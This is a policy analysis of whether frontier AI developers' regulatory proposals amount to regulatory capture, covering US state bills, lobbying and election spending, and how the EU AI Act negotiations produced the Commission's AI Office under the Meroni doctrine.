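The draft is better evidence that developers try to shape their regulator than that they try to burden rivals. Strict limits on the government's power to block models would protect every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. Hashim suggests that Anthropic, which the administration had already targeted, was mainly trying to protect itself. The motive is understandable, and some of the limits would guard against real abuse, but together they would have left a regulator that could rarely block a model.

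### State laws, lobbying and election money

State bills are a useful test because they could bind developers sooner than a federal agency could. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them, and that Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he admitted uncertainty. The revision also dropped a planned government body to oversee AI, according to Ding's *Anthropic thinks benefits of California’s AI bill may outweigh costs*. The governor vetoed the revised bill.

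A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to back its successor, SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The bill, now law, requires the biggest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 15 days. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. By 2026 it was urging states to go further, and Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

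This record is evidence against the charge that Anthropic only wants regulation later, or somewhere else. That evidence is weaker because the October draft would have overridden parts of the state laws that the company had supported, and because Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK's voluntary tests.

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for a federal override of state rules on frontier AI, when no federal law existed to replace them. OpenAI has since become more accepting of state laws. Pielemeier and colleagues describe its policy of "reverse federalism", under which OpenAI treats state laws as a step toward a national standard and asks each state to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. OpenAI still wants federal law to eventually replace state laws. Google's 2026 plan has no explicit position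 on overriding them.

The newer companies have rapidly increased their lobbying, according to federal filings. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though it also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and many other subjects. These totals do not show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation.

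Election money is easier to interpret. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than a company donation would be. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. Meta set up its own committees that year to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

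Stigler's theory works best for an industry with a common interest. AI developers and their executives are paying to defeat each other's candidates, which makes it harder for any of them to capture Congress. But one company can still hold up a bill. In October 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...* (2026), which cites Punchbowl. Whether this was capture depends on whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

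Developers may also ask for rules because they expect them anyway. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for an AI law, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company that expects a law does better to propose one than to leave the drafting to others. That would explain why so many plans appeared in 2026, but a company would have this reason to propose a plan whether the plan was good or bad.

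### Objections from smaller and open-weight developers

In the best-known accusation, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. According to EconoTimes, he has since objected that a threshold based on training computation could raise costs for smaller companies and independent developers.

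Regulation could help large developers even if they are sincere about the risks. They already have security teams, lawyers and contacts in government, and they already test their models. A law that required security measures and testing would change little for them, but a newcomer would have to build all of this before it could compete. Officials would also learn what good practice looks like from the companies that already follow it. Axios similarly expects certification to be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

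Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, as one of the competitors pushing back. In the title of its response, Cohere asks who gets to define the rules for AI. The question applies most directly to SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, because those three companies would write standards that might later apply to companies with no say in them.

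Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a further objection unrelated to size. Anthropic's framework would allow orders restricting a model already in use, which these developers could not obey because they cannot recall the copies. Such a rule would favour Anthropic's and OpenAI's way of doing business over Meta's, even if lawmakers wrote it with no thought of competition. The rule may still be right, since a dangerous model is a bigger problem if nobody can withdraw it. Google joined a statement endorsing open-weight models in July 2026, which would be surprising if it were trying to shut them out.

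One clause in the framework would help established developers more directly, by creating channels for reporting "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. There is a safety reason for this, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the clause would also protect the original developer's sales.

Other critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, argues that Anthropic has focused on possible future disasters since its first safety policy and neglected harm from present technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If developers persuade Congress that biological weapons and escaped models are the problem, the new regulator will have no mandate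 to examine faulty products. That would be a subtle kind of capture, because the companies would have influenced what the agency examines without influencing its decisions.

This criticism fairly describes what the agency would leave out. It explains the companies' motives less convincingly, because a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to tell legislators that its products might kill thousands of people. The two kinds of harm also overlap. The same article mentions that people have used Claude in attempts to create malware and steal Mexican government data, and Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks.

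### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Rules that protect the public can still favour large firms, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) shows with examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can afford the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the business.

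Suppose an AI law cost every covered developer $5 million a year for audits, reports and staff. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in annual AI revenue, but 25% for a firm with $20 million, which is probably more than its profit.

Anthropic's threshold of $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending removes this cost for the small firm unless investors give it over $1 billion a year for research, in which case $5 million would be less than 0.5% of its research budget. Fernandez found it hard to imagine a start-up reaching the revenue figure. Anthropic has since raised that figure. In 2025, its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave an example cutoff of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending.

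A threshold moves the disadvantage to medium-sized firms. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay about 0.8% of it, about 17 times the share that the $10 billion firm pays. Since a firm just below $500 million would pay nothing, some firms might limit their growth or split up to stay under the threshold. But the cost is small compared with that of training a frontier model, and a law could make the increase at the threshold more gradual by introducing the duties in stages. Delays could matter more than fees, because waiting a month for an evaluator hurts a firm with one product more than a firm with twenty.

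The rules could also affect exempt firms indirectly. Many start-ups build on a larger company's model, so they would pay part of that company's costs through higher prices and would lose access if a court blocked the model. Small developers could also lose their exemption if the rules later switched to a threshold based on what models can do.

The objection that these plans mainly burden small rivals is weak against a law that exempts smaller developers, as Anthropic's threshold would. The companies asking for the law would have to meet most of its requirements, and Amodei wants penalties that rise with global revenue, so the largest developers would risk the largest fines. The objection is stronger against rules without a size exemption and against standards that a few companies write for everyone else.

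A company can also profit from a good rule. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict, when a regulation may serve both better than no regulation would. An airline gains from strict safety inspections if they persuade people to fly. A careful AI developer gains from a law that stops careless competitors from undercutting it, and so does the public. Legislators can therefore judge the main idea of a proposal without determining its author's motives. Motives matter more in the details that few people outside the industry can check, such as how an evaluator qualifies or how much proof a court demands. Those parts of Anthropic's draft differed most from the company's published plan.

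## Agency, board or Commission office in EU law

The American plans differ mainly in the powers a regulator would have over developers. In the EU, those powers depend on the type of body, because the treaties determine which institutions hold power over companies and the courts limit how much of it other bodies may use. An EU supervisor for AI could be a decentralised agency, a board of national authorities, or a department of the European Commission.

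### Three forms of supervisor

A decentralised agency is a separate body that an EU law creates for a particular task. It has legal personality, so it can own property, employ staff and go to court in its own name. Agencies' powers vary widely. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a committee of national experts assesses a drug's trials and gives an opinion, but the Commission decides whether to authorise the drug. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit-rating agencies itself and can fine them or withdraw their registration.

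A board brings national regulators together. On the European Data Protection Board, the heads of the national privacy authorities sit with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. National authorities investigate companies, and the Board settles disputes between the authorities. In 2023, for example, Ireland's authority did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Board instructed it to impose a fine, and the authority fined Meta €1.2 billion.

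A department of the Commission has no legal existence of its own. Its officials investigate and draft, but any decision is legally the Commission's. EU competition law works this way, and the commissioners can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Today's AI Office is also part of a Commission department.

| | EMA | ESMA | Data Protection Board | Commission department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
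| Legal personality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Budget | Mostly fees from drug companies | EU budget, national authorities and fees | Part of the Data Protection Supervisor's budget | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Who appoints the head | Its management board, from the Commission's candidates | The Council, once Parliament agrees | Its members elect a chair | The Commission |
| Commission's role inside | Two votes on the management board | A seat without a vote | A seat without a vote | Full control |
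| Power to bind firms | Little; the Commission authorises drugs | Fines for some firms, temporary bans on some trades | Only through national authorities | All the powers the law gives the Commission |

Legal personality matters less than independence. Commission departments handle some of the largest fines in the world without being separate legal persons. The Data Protection Board has legal personality but cannot fine anyone. The treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, but commissioners also negotiate trade agreements, and Parliament can force them all to resign. A Commission department investigating an American AI developer could therefore come under pressure during a trade dispute. An agency would be better protected, as long as it could make the final decision itself.

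### The Meroni judgment

The main legal limit on EU agencies comes from a dispute about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, ran the European Coal and Steel Community. Imported scrap cost more than local scrap, so steelmakers that used scrap had to pay into a fund that evened out the difference. The High Authority left the scheme to two private-law bodies in Brussels, and the fund itself set the contribution rate.

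*The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Patrin, 2021) reconstructs the Meroni case from the court's files. In October 1956 the High Authority ordered two Italian steel companies, both called Meroni, to pay overdue sums. The companies complained that nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies had calculated the sums. The High Authority answered that it had not given full reasons because it had delegated the work. In 1958 the court annulled both orders.

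The judges allowed the High Authority to delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court could check their use against objective criteria. The Authority could not delegate discretion wide enough to let another body make economic policy. That would shift responsibility to a body the treaty had not chosen, and companies would lose the protection they got from the treaty's division of powers among the institutions.

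This went further than the case required. Patrin shows that the companies argued mainly about missing reasons and discrimination, and the judges raised the balance of powers on their own initiative. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General who advised them, would have accepted delegation as long as companies kept their full legal protection. In *Romano* (1981), the court added that such a body could not adopt acts with the force of law.

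Lawyers came to apply the *Meroni* doctrine to EU agencies, although the bodies in that case were private. The doctrine resembles the American one that Alpine Securities used against FINRA, but it applies more widely, because it also limits how much discretion a public agency may have.

### The short-selling judgment

The court loosened this limit in January 2014. A short seller sells shares it does not own, hoping to buy them more cheaply later. After the financial crisis, the EU gave ESMA the power to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency, and the United Kingdom asked the court to annul that power as too broad and too political. The court refused. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014), lists the conditions that made the power acceptable:

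- There must be a threat to the EU's financial markets or financial stability that crosses borders, and national authorities must have failed to deal with it adequately.
- ESMA must consider whether its measure would reduce the threat, and must not do disproportionate harm to the markets.
- It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify national authorities, and review the measure at least every three months.

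The Commission could also define in more detail what counts as a threat. ESMA still had to judge whether a threat existed and what to do about it, but a court could check that judgement against the conditions.

Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014) restates *Meroni* after this ruling as allowing an agency discretion if the EU legislature created it and the law limits that discretion through conditions and criteria. The agency's decisions can apply to one company or to everyone. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) adds that one of the old reasons for caution, which was Roemer's main concern in 1958, had weakened because the Lisbon Treaty explicitly lets the EU courts review what agencies do.

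The judgment also addressed the legal basis for ESMA's power, which may matter as much for AI. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen had advised the court to annul the power because he thought it rested on the wrong treaty article, not because ESMA could bind companies. The EU had adopted the law under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits measures that harmonise national rules for the single market. Jääskinen argued that replacing a national decision with an EU one was not harmonisation, and that the right basis was Article 352, which requires every government to agree. The court accepted Article 114, under which a qualified majority of governments is enough. The AI Act rests mainly on the same article, so one reluctant country could not have stopped an AI agency.

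Repasi thinks the court's reasoning applies beyond emergencies, because it requires an agency's powers to be precise, not to be a last resort. But the court's press release described ESMA's power as a last resort "in very specific circumstances", which left some doubt in 2014. A later case on the Single Resolution Board supports Repasi. The board, an EU agency despite its name, decides whether to rescue or restructure a failing bank under EU rules or leave it to national insolvency law. Budinska (2025), in *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine*, explains that an appeal by the Latvian bank ABLV raised the question of whether the board needed the Commission's approval to decide not to act. The court ruled in December 2025 that it did not, and the board reported that the judges found this power consistent with *Meroni*.

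The agency can leave a bank to national law without an EU institution's approval, but it needs that approval to intervene at the expense of shareholders and creditors. In a case about the Russian bank Sberbank, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) treated the agency's rescue plan as a preparatory act, which the Commission then had to endorse. Legislators had drafted this procedure with *Meroni* in mind.

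### What this means for an AI agency

*Meroni* therefore does not rule out an AI agency that can punish companies, but it affects how legislators would have to write the law.

An AI law could limit an agency's discretion over fines by specifying how to calculate them. The EU's rules on credit-rating agencies do this by listing the possible breaches, giving a range of fines for each, and adjusting the amount for factors such as intent or prompt self-reporting. If an AI law said only that the agency could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, a company with a turnover of €10 billion might pay anything up to €300 million. If the law instead set the fine for withholding documents at 1% of turnover, and increased it by half when the developer acted deliberately, the same company would pay €100 million or €150 million, and a judge could check the calculation. The EU gave fining powers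 to another agency, its Anti-Money Laundering Authority, in 2024.

An agency could easily apply a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, since it need only check the developer's records, but judging systemic risk is harder. The agency would have much more discretion if it had to decide whether a model below the threshold was equally dangerous, or whether a model's benefits justified leaving it on the market. Without settled tests, a court would have little to check the decision against. The law could list the relevant evidence, such as test results and the number of users, and let the Commission update the list.

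For emergencies, legislators could copy ESMA's conditions and let the agency suspend a model for three months if it posed a serious threat in several countries and national authorities had not dealt with the threat. For permanent decisions, they could copy the EMA's procedure and have the agency evaluate the model and the Commission decide. The Commission nearly always follows the EMA's opinions on medicines, so experts have most of the influence in practice. But a commissioner who disliked an opinion about a politically important AI company could reject it, a risk that an independent agency should reduce.

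The treaties already make the Commission the EU's executive, so it can exercise broad discretion without the precise drafting that an agency's powers require. This gives a Commission department a legal advantage in supervising AI, where the rules are bound to be vague at first. The advantage would shrink as tests improved and legislators could define an agency's powers more precisely.

### From a robotics agency to a board

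The early proposals gave the agency too little power to come near these limits. The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 asked for an agency of regulators and outside experts to monitor robotics, identify good practice and recommend new rules. The agency might also have managed an EU register of advanced robots. *Meroni* does not prevent an agency from giving advice or keeping a register.

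In February 2020 the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed rules for high-risk uses but no new agency. It wanted a framework in which national authorities would cooperate, exchange information and advise on standards. This was partly because authorities for medicines, aviation, finance and data protection already existed, and the Commission did not want the new structure to duplicate their work.

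Parliament was preparing its own recommendations at the same time. According to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, Iban García del Blanco, the Spanish Socialist responsible for the ethics recommendations, included a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence and a European certificate of ethical compliance in his draft. The agency would have written common criteria for assessing high-risk technologies, and national bodies would have done the assessments. Companies would have had to meet the agency's criteria, so its role would have gone beyond the advisory one of 2017.

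The legal affairs committee discussed the draft on 12 May 2020. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020), most political groups questioned the agency, from the liberals of Renew Europe to the conservative and far-right groups. García del Blanco was willing to drop the agency only if colleagues showed that it would add nothing, not just to save money. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* records that Voss, a German Christian Democrat who was writing the parallel report on liability, proposed deleting a passage that repeated Parliament's call for an agency. PYMNTS later cited the budget as the reason for conservative members' resistance.

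The final text dropped the agency. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the version that left the committee in October, calls for each country to name a supervisory authority. It leaves coordination to "the Commission and/or" any EU bodies the law might designate, and calls on the Commission to find the best arrangement. Its examples are all existing bodies: the EU's cybersecurity agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Ombudsman. The report keeps the certificate and a modest suggestion for a centre of expertise. Parliament adopted the text on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020).

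That large majority is weak evidence of support for an agency, since the members who opposed one had already got what they wanted. The text left open the possibility of an agency, and one paragraph included a warning that any European body with coordinating duties would need money and staff.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, left most enforcement to national authorities. They would check high-risk systems, order companies to correct or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If one country objected to another's measure, the Commission would decide whether the measure was justified.

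A new European Artificial Intelligence Board would bring together the national supervisors and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Its membership would resemble that of the European Data Protection Board, but it would be much weaker, with no legal personality and the power to issue only opinions and recommendations. The Commission would chair it, prepare its meetings and provide its staff. It would lack the power to overrule a reluctant national authority, which the Data Protection Board used against Ireland's.

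The explanatory memorandum to the proposal estimated that each country would need between one and 25 full-time staff, depending on what it already had, or between 27 and 675 people across the 27 countries. The low figure reflects the plan's main attraction. National authorities already inspected machines, toys and medical devices, and could add AI to their work without waiting for the EU to create, house and staff an agency.

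The same estimate also supports creating an agency, because a country with a single AI specialist could hardly examine a complicated system, and 27 teams might reach different conclusions about the same product. Parliament had made a similar point about consistency in 2017, when it stressed challenges that cross borders. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) continued to argue for an agency after the proposal appeared, and drew up terms of reference for one with outside stakeholders.

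The plan to rely on national authorities was defensible for the systems that legislators had in mind in 2021. A hiring tool or a surgical robot has a specific purpose and a customer in a specific country, and a local inspector often knows the industry. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which a handful of mostly American companies would soon be selling in every member state. National authorities have no local knowledge to contribute to supervising such a model, and each of the 27 would need nearly all the same expertise.

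In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the Commission's dominant role in the AI Board and asked for a more autonomous body that could act on its own initiative. By 2023 Parliament wanted to replace the AI Board with an independent AI Office.

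## How the AI Act negotiations produced the AI Office

Most EU laws need the agreement of both the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national government ministers vote. Each agrees on its own version of the Commission's proposal, and negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council agreed on its version of the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament agreed on its version in June 2023. The final law put an AI supervisor inside the Commission, which neither version had done.

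### The Council's stronger Board

The governments kept the AI Board from the 2021 proposal but did not want the Commission to chair it or approve its internal rules. Under their version, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), each country would send one representative for three years, and one of them would chair the Board. The representatives would adopt the Board's internal rules by a two-thirds majority, while the Commission would attend without a vote and provide administrative help.

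This made the Board more independent of the Commission, as the EU's data protection authorities had asked, but the Board would have been a committee of government representatives. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a full member in the Commission's proposal, would have been only an observer.

The Board would still have had no power over companies. It could issue opinions on its own initiative and support cross-border investigations if the national authorities concerned agreed. National authorities would continue to inspect and fine companies. To help countries with few specialists, the Commission would set up a central pool of independent experts and designate at least one EU testing facility.

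The Council also added rules for "general purpose AI". Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to it, but only after the Commission adopted a further measure adapting them, and the governments would keep "the final say" on how they applied. The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December.

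### Parliament's AI Office

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work in Parliament. As co-rapporteurs, they drafted the compromises on which the political groups would vote. One of their drafts replaced the Board with an AI Office that PYMNTS described as "a little short of a new EU agency". If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a case, the Office would have to issue a binding decision within three months.

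Two European Parliament committees approved a version of the AI Act that included an AI Office on 11 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted LIBRE and IMCO's position on AI Act*. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The amendments would have created an independent body in Brussels with legal personality (European Parliament, 2024). Each national supervisory authority would have had one vote on its management board, while the Commission and three other EU bodies would have had seats without votes. The board would have appointed an executive director, who could not take instructions from any government. An advisory forum of companies, civil society groups, trade unions and academics would have met at least four times a year.

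Parliament gave the Office a long list of tasks, including these:

- Advise national authorities and the Commission, and issue opinions on standards, guidelines and possible changes to the law.
- Mediate in serious disagreements between authorities, and coordinate their joint investigations.
- Help to build an EU pool of experts and support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under supervision.
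- Report every year on how the law was working, including a review of serious incidents.
- Monitor foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and hold regular talks with their developers about compliance.
- Set guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", keep a record of known runs, and report every year on the spread and use of foundation models.

The last task would have given the EU a register of large training runs, though the duties Parliament proposed for developers did not depend on a model's size.

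The Office lacked nearly all of a regulator's enforcement powers. National authorities would carry out unannounced inspections, examine training data, order corrections and impose fines. Mediation had replaced the binding decisions on disputes that the co-rapporteurs had proposed. The Office would learn of serious incidents involving high-risk systems only once a year, unless an infringement was likely to affect other countries.

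Suppose an American developer sold a model in every member state without the risk testing that Parliament wanted. A national authority that suspected a widespread breach, or one likely to affect at least 45 million people (about a tenth of the EU's population), would inform the Office and could ask the other authorities to start a joint investigation. The Office would coordinate the investigation, but only the authorities would have investigative powers. They could fine the developer up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The Office could not overrule any of them if they disagreed about the case.

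One clause did give the Office the power to decide whether a national authority's measure against a system was justified when the system complied with the law but still posed a serious risk. But the next paragraph of the same article calls this the Commission's decision, so the clause may have been a drafting mistake.

### Why Parliament did not ask for an agency

Parliament's Office would have had legal personality, a management board and a director, much like a decentralised agency. But Parliament wrote that the EU should consider creating "an AI agency" later, if the Office could not ensure consistent application of the law and efficient enforcement across borders. Two years after the law began to apply, the Commission would examine whether the Office needed more powers and resources, and after five years, whether the EU needed an agency.

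Money was one reason for this caution. Conservative members had resisted earlier proposals for an agency because of the cost, and the EU's long-term budget was already fixed until 2027. Parliament required that the Office be "adequately funded and staffed" but did not specify a budget or number of staff. The large majority in June suggests that the compromise was acceptable to many conservatives, although members were voting on the whole law, not just the Office.

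National governments had also resisted an agency with real enforcement powers, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. Such an agency would have taken work away from their own authorities, and the Council had just spent a year and a half designing a Board to keep national governments in control. *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Italy, Germany and other countries were still resisting in January 2026, asking for limits on the Commission's plans for more central enforcement.

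An agency would also have taken a long time to set up. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2021, nine cities competed to host it, and it is not due to start supervising firms directly until 2028. Parliament avoided a similar contest by putting the AI Office in Brussels. Legislators would have had to draft any agency's powers carefully to comply with the *Meroni* doctrine, but the doctrine was probably less of an obstacle than money and national control, since Parliament's Office had hardly any powers that it could limit.

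### How general-purpose models changed the question

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but by the time Parliament voted, ChatGPT had made them the best-known kind of AI. Parliament responded by putting duties on the developers of all foundation models, whatever risk category their customers' products fell into. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that this was the first time the term "foundation model" entered the legal text. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing.

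National supervision fits these models poorly, partly because all 27 authorities would need the same expertise. Parliament acknowledged that such expertise was lacking and that outside auditing methods were still being developed. It was also unclear which authority should lead a case that involved several countries. Parliament wanted it to be the authority of the country where the infringement took place. The French authority should clearly lead if a company in Lyon uses a biased hiring tool, but if a developer in California fails to test a model properly and then sells it in all 27 countries, the infringement has no obvious location in the EU.

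The Digital Services Act of 2022 had already put the Commission in charge of directly supervising online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, while leaving most smaller services to national authorities. Like these platforms, model developers are few and sell the same service throughout the EU. The Commission could therefore supervise them without taking over work that national authorities were already doing.

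### The trilogues of autumn 2023

The trilogues began on 14 June 2023, the day of Parliament's vote, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (2023). At the meeting of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested two levels of duties for foundation models. Developers would follow good practice in areas such as documentation and testing, and some models would face further duties, such as outside audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) describes this as a spoken proposal, not yet a legal text.

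Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, reported that Tudorache saw three main obstacles before the meeting of 24 October: foundation models, governance, and the police exceptions that governments wanted. The negotiators made progress that evening and set the next round for 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. An agreement on different levels of duties for different models seemed close.

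Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2023, then proposed a supervisor for these duties. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarizes the plan of 7 November, under which only the Commission would investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation-model developers. It could act on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to the models. The plan would have given the Commission far more power than the 2021 proposal or either of the later versions.

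In a Council of the European Union note to the other governments, the Spanish presidency wrote that national authorities would continue to supervise AI systems. It said that the new rules for general-purpose models, if the governments accepted them, would need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". The AI Office would be created for this purpose. It would keep the name Parliament had chosen, but would supervise these models itself instead of coordinating national authorities responsible for all supervision.

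The condition in that note mattered because France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest governments, were not ready to accept the rules. On 10 November a technical meeting broke up after they opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, which became public about a week later, proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what a model could do, its limits and how they had tested it. A governance body could help to write guidelines and check the model cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the governments would consider them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

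The three governments wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as IBM had advocated in the US Senate that May. They also hoped to protect young European developers from costs that larger American companies could more easily afford. Their plan had the same weakness as Google's later proposal for audits, because a developer could satisfy a code that required little. The plan would also have left a central supervisor with hardly anything to enforce.

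### The December deal

The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December, after about 36 hours of negotiation. The negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding this part of the deal, and traces much of its content to Parliament's position and its structure to the Council's.

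France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted. Developers would help write codes of practice and could use them to show that they complied with the law. But the duties would come from the law itself, and the Commission could fine a developer that broke them.

The negotiators put the AI Office inside the Commission and kept the AI Board almost as the Council had designed it, with one representative from each country and a national representative as chair. They also kept Parliament's advisory forum and added a scientific panel to warn the Office about risks. They dropped the management board and independent director that Parliament had proposed.

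Parliament therefore got almost none of the independence it had asked for, but the supervisor got much stronger powers than Parliament had proposed. The Office can evaluate models and prepare fines, whereas Parliament's version could mostly coordinate and advise. This was probably the better outcome for general-purpose models, because a company that refused to cooperate would have little to fear from an independent body that could not investigate or punish it. The drawback was that a commissioner who also has to think about trade and industrial policy would make the final decisions.

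Parliament's June text had left investigations and fines to national authorities, so in the autumn Parliament had no proposal to defend for a body with both independence and power. It might have done better to ask for one. Once the negotiators agreed that models needed a central supervisor with real powers, the Commission was the only EU body that could start quickly and already had the legal standing.

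### A Commission department created before the law

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, while Parliament and the governments were still examining the December deal, as Agence Europe's *AI Act* reported. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February. It gives as its reason the need to start preparations as soon as possible. Parliament did not approve the AI Act until 13 March, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

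The Office became part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy. The department's yearly management plan covers the Office's work. According to a footnote, the Office is not even a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a category for shared administrative bodies with somewhat more separate budgets.

The Commission also avoided the cost of a new agency. It would staff the Office with officials from the same department and pay other employees by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, an existing technology fund. A leaked draft had given the Office its own budget line, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, but the final decision does not mention one. According to the law firm CMS, the Office was to begin with 140 employees,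 60 of whom already worked for the Commission.

The decision describes the Office's enforcement work in modest terms. The Office would develop tests for general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible breaches and help prepare the Commission's decisions. It would also promote AI by supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy systems and by working with start-ups. The IAEA has a similar dual role in nuclear energy. An office that both oversees and promotes an industry may understand it better, but its officials may hesitate to punish companies they are supposed to support.

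The final Act defines the "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. This avoids the limits of *Meroni*, but it also lets the Commission reorganise the Office largely on its own, whereas reorganising the body in Parliament's version would have required a new law.

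Parliament's idea of a later agency survived in the Act's review clause. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must report on how enforcement is organised and whether the EU may need an agency, according to SpringLex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*. The Commission must therefore judge whether it should give up some of its power, though Parliament and the governments can draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

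### What industry asked for

Companies lobbied hard on the rules for models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate model developers as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics of the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them. The count shows that they had access to officials, but it doesn't show what they asked for or whether they got it.

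OpenAI's requests are better known because TIME published a paper the company sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed a draft amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if people might mistake their text or images for human work. Parliament's final version did not include that amendment.

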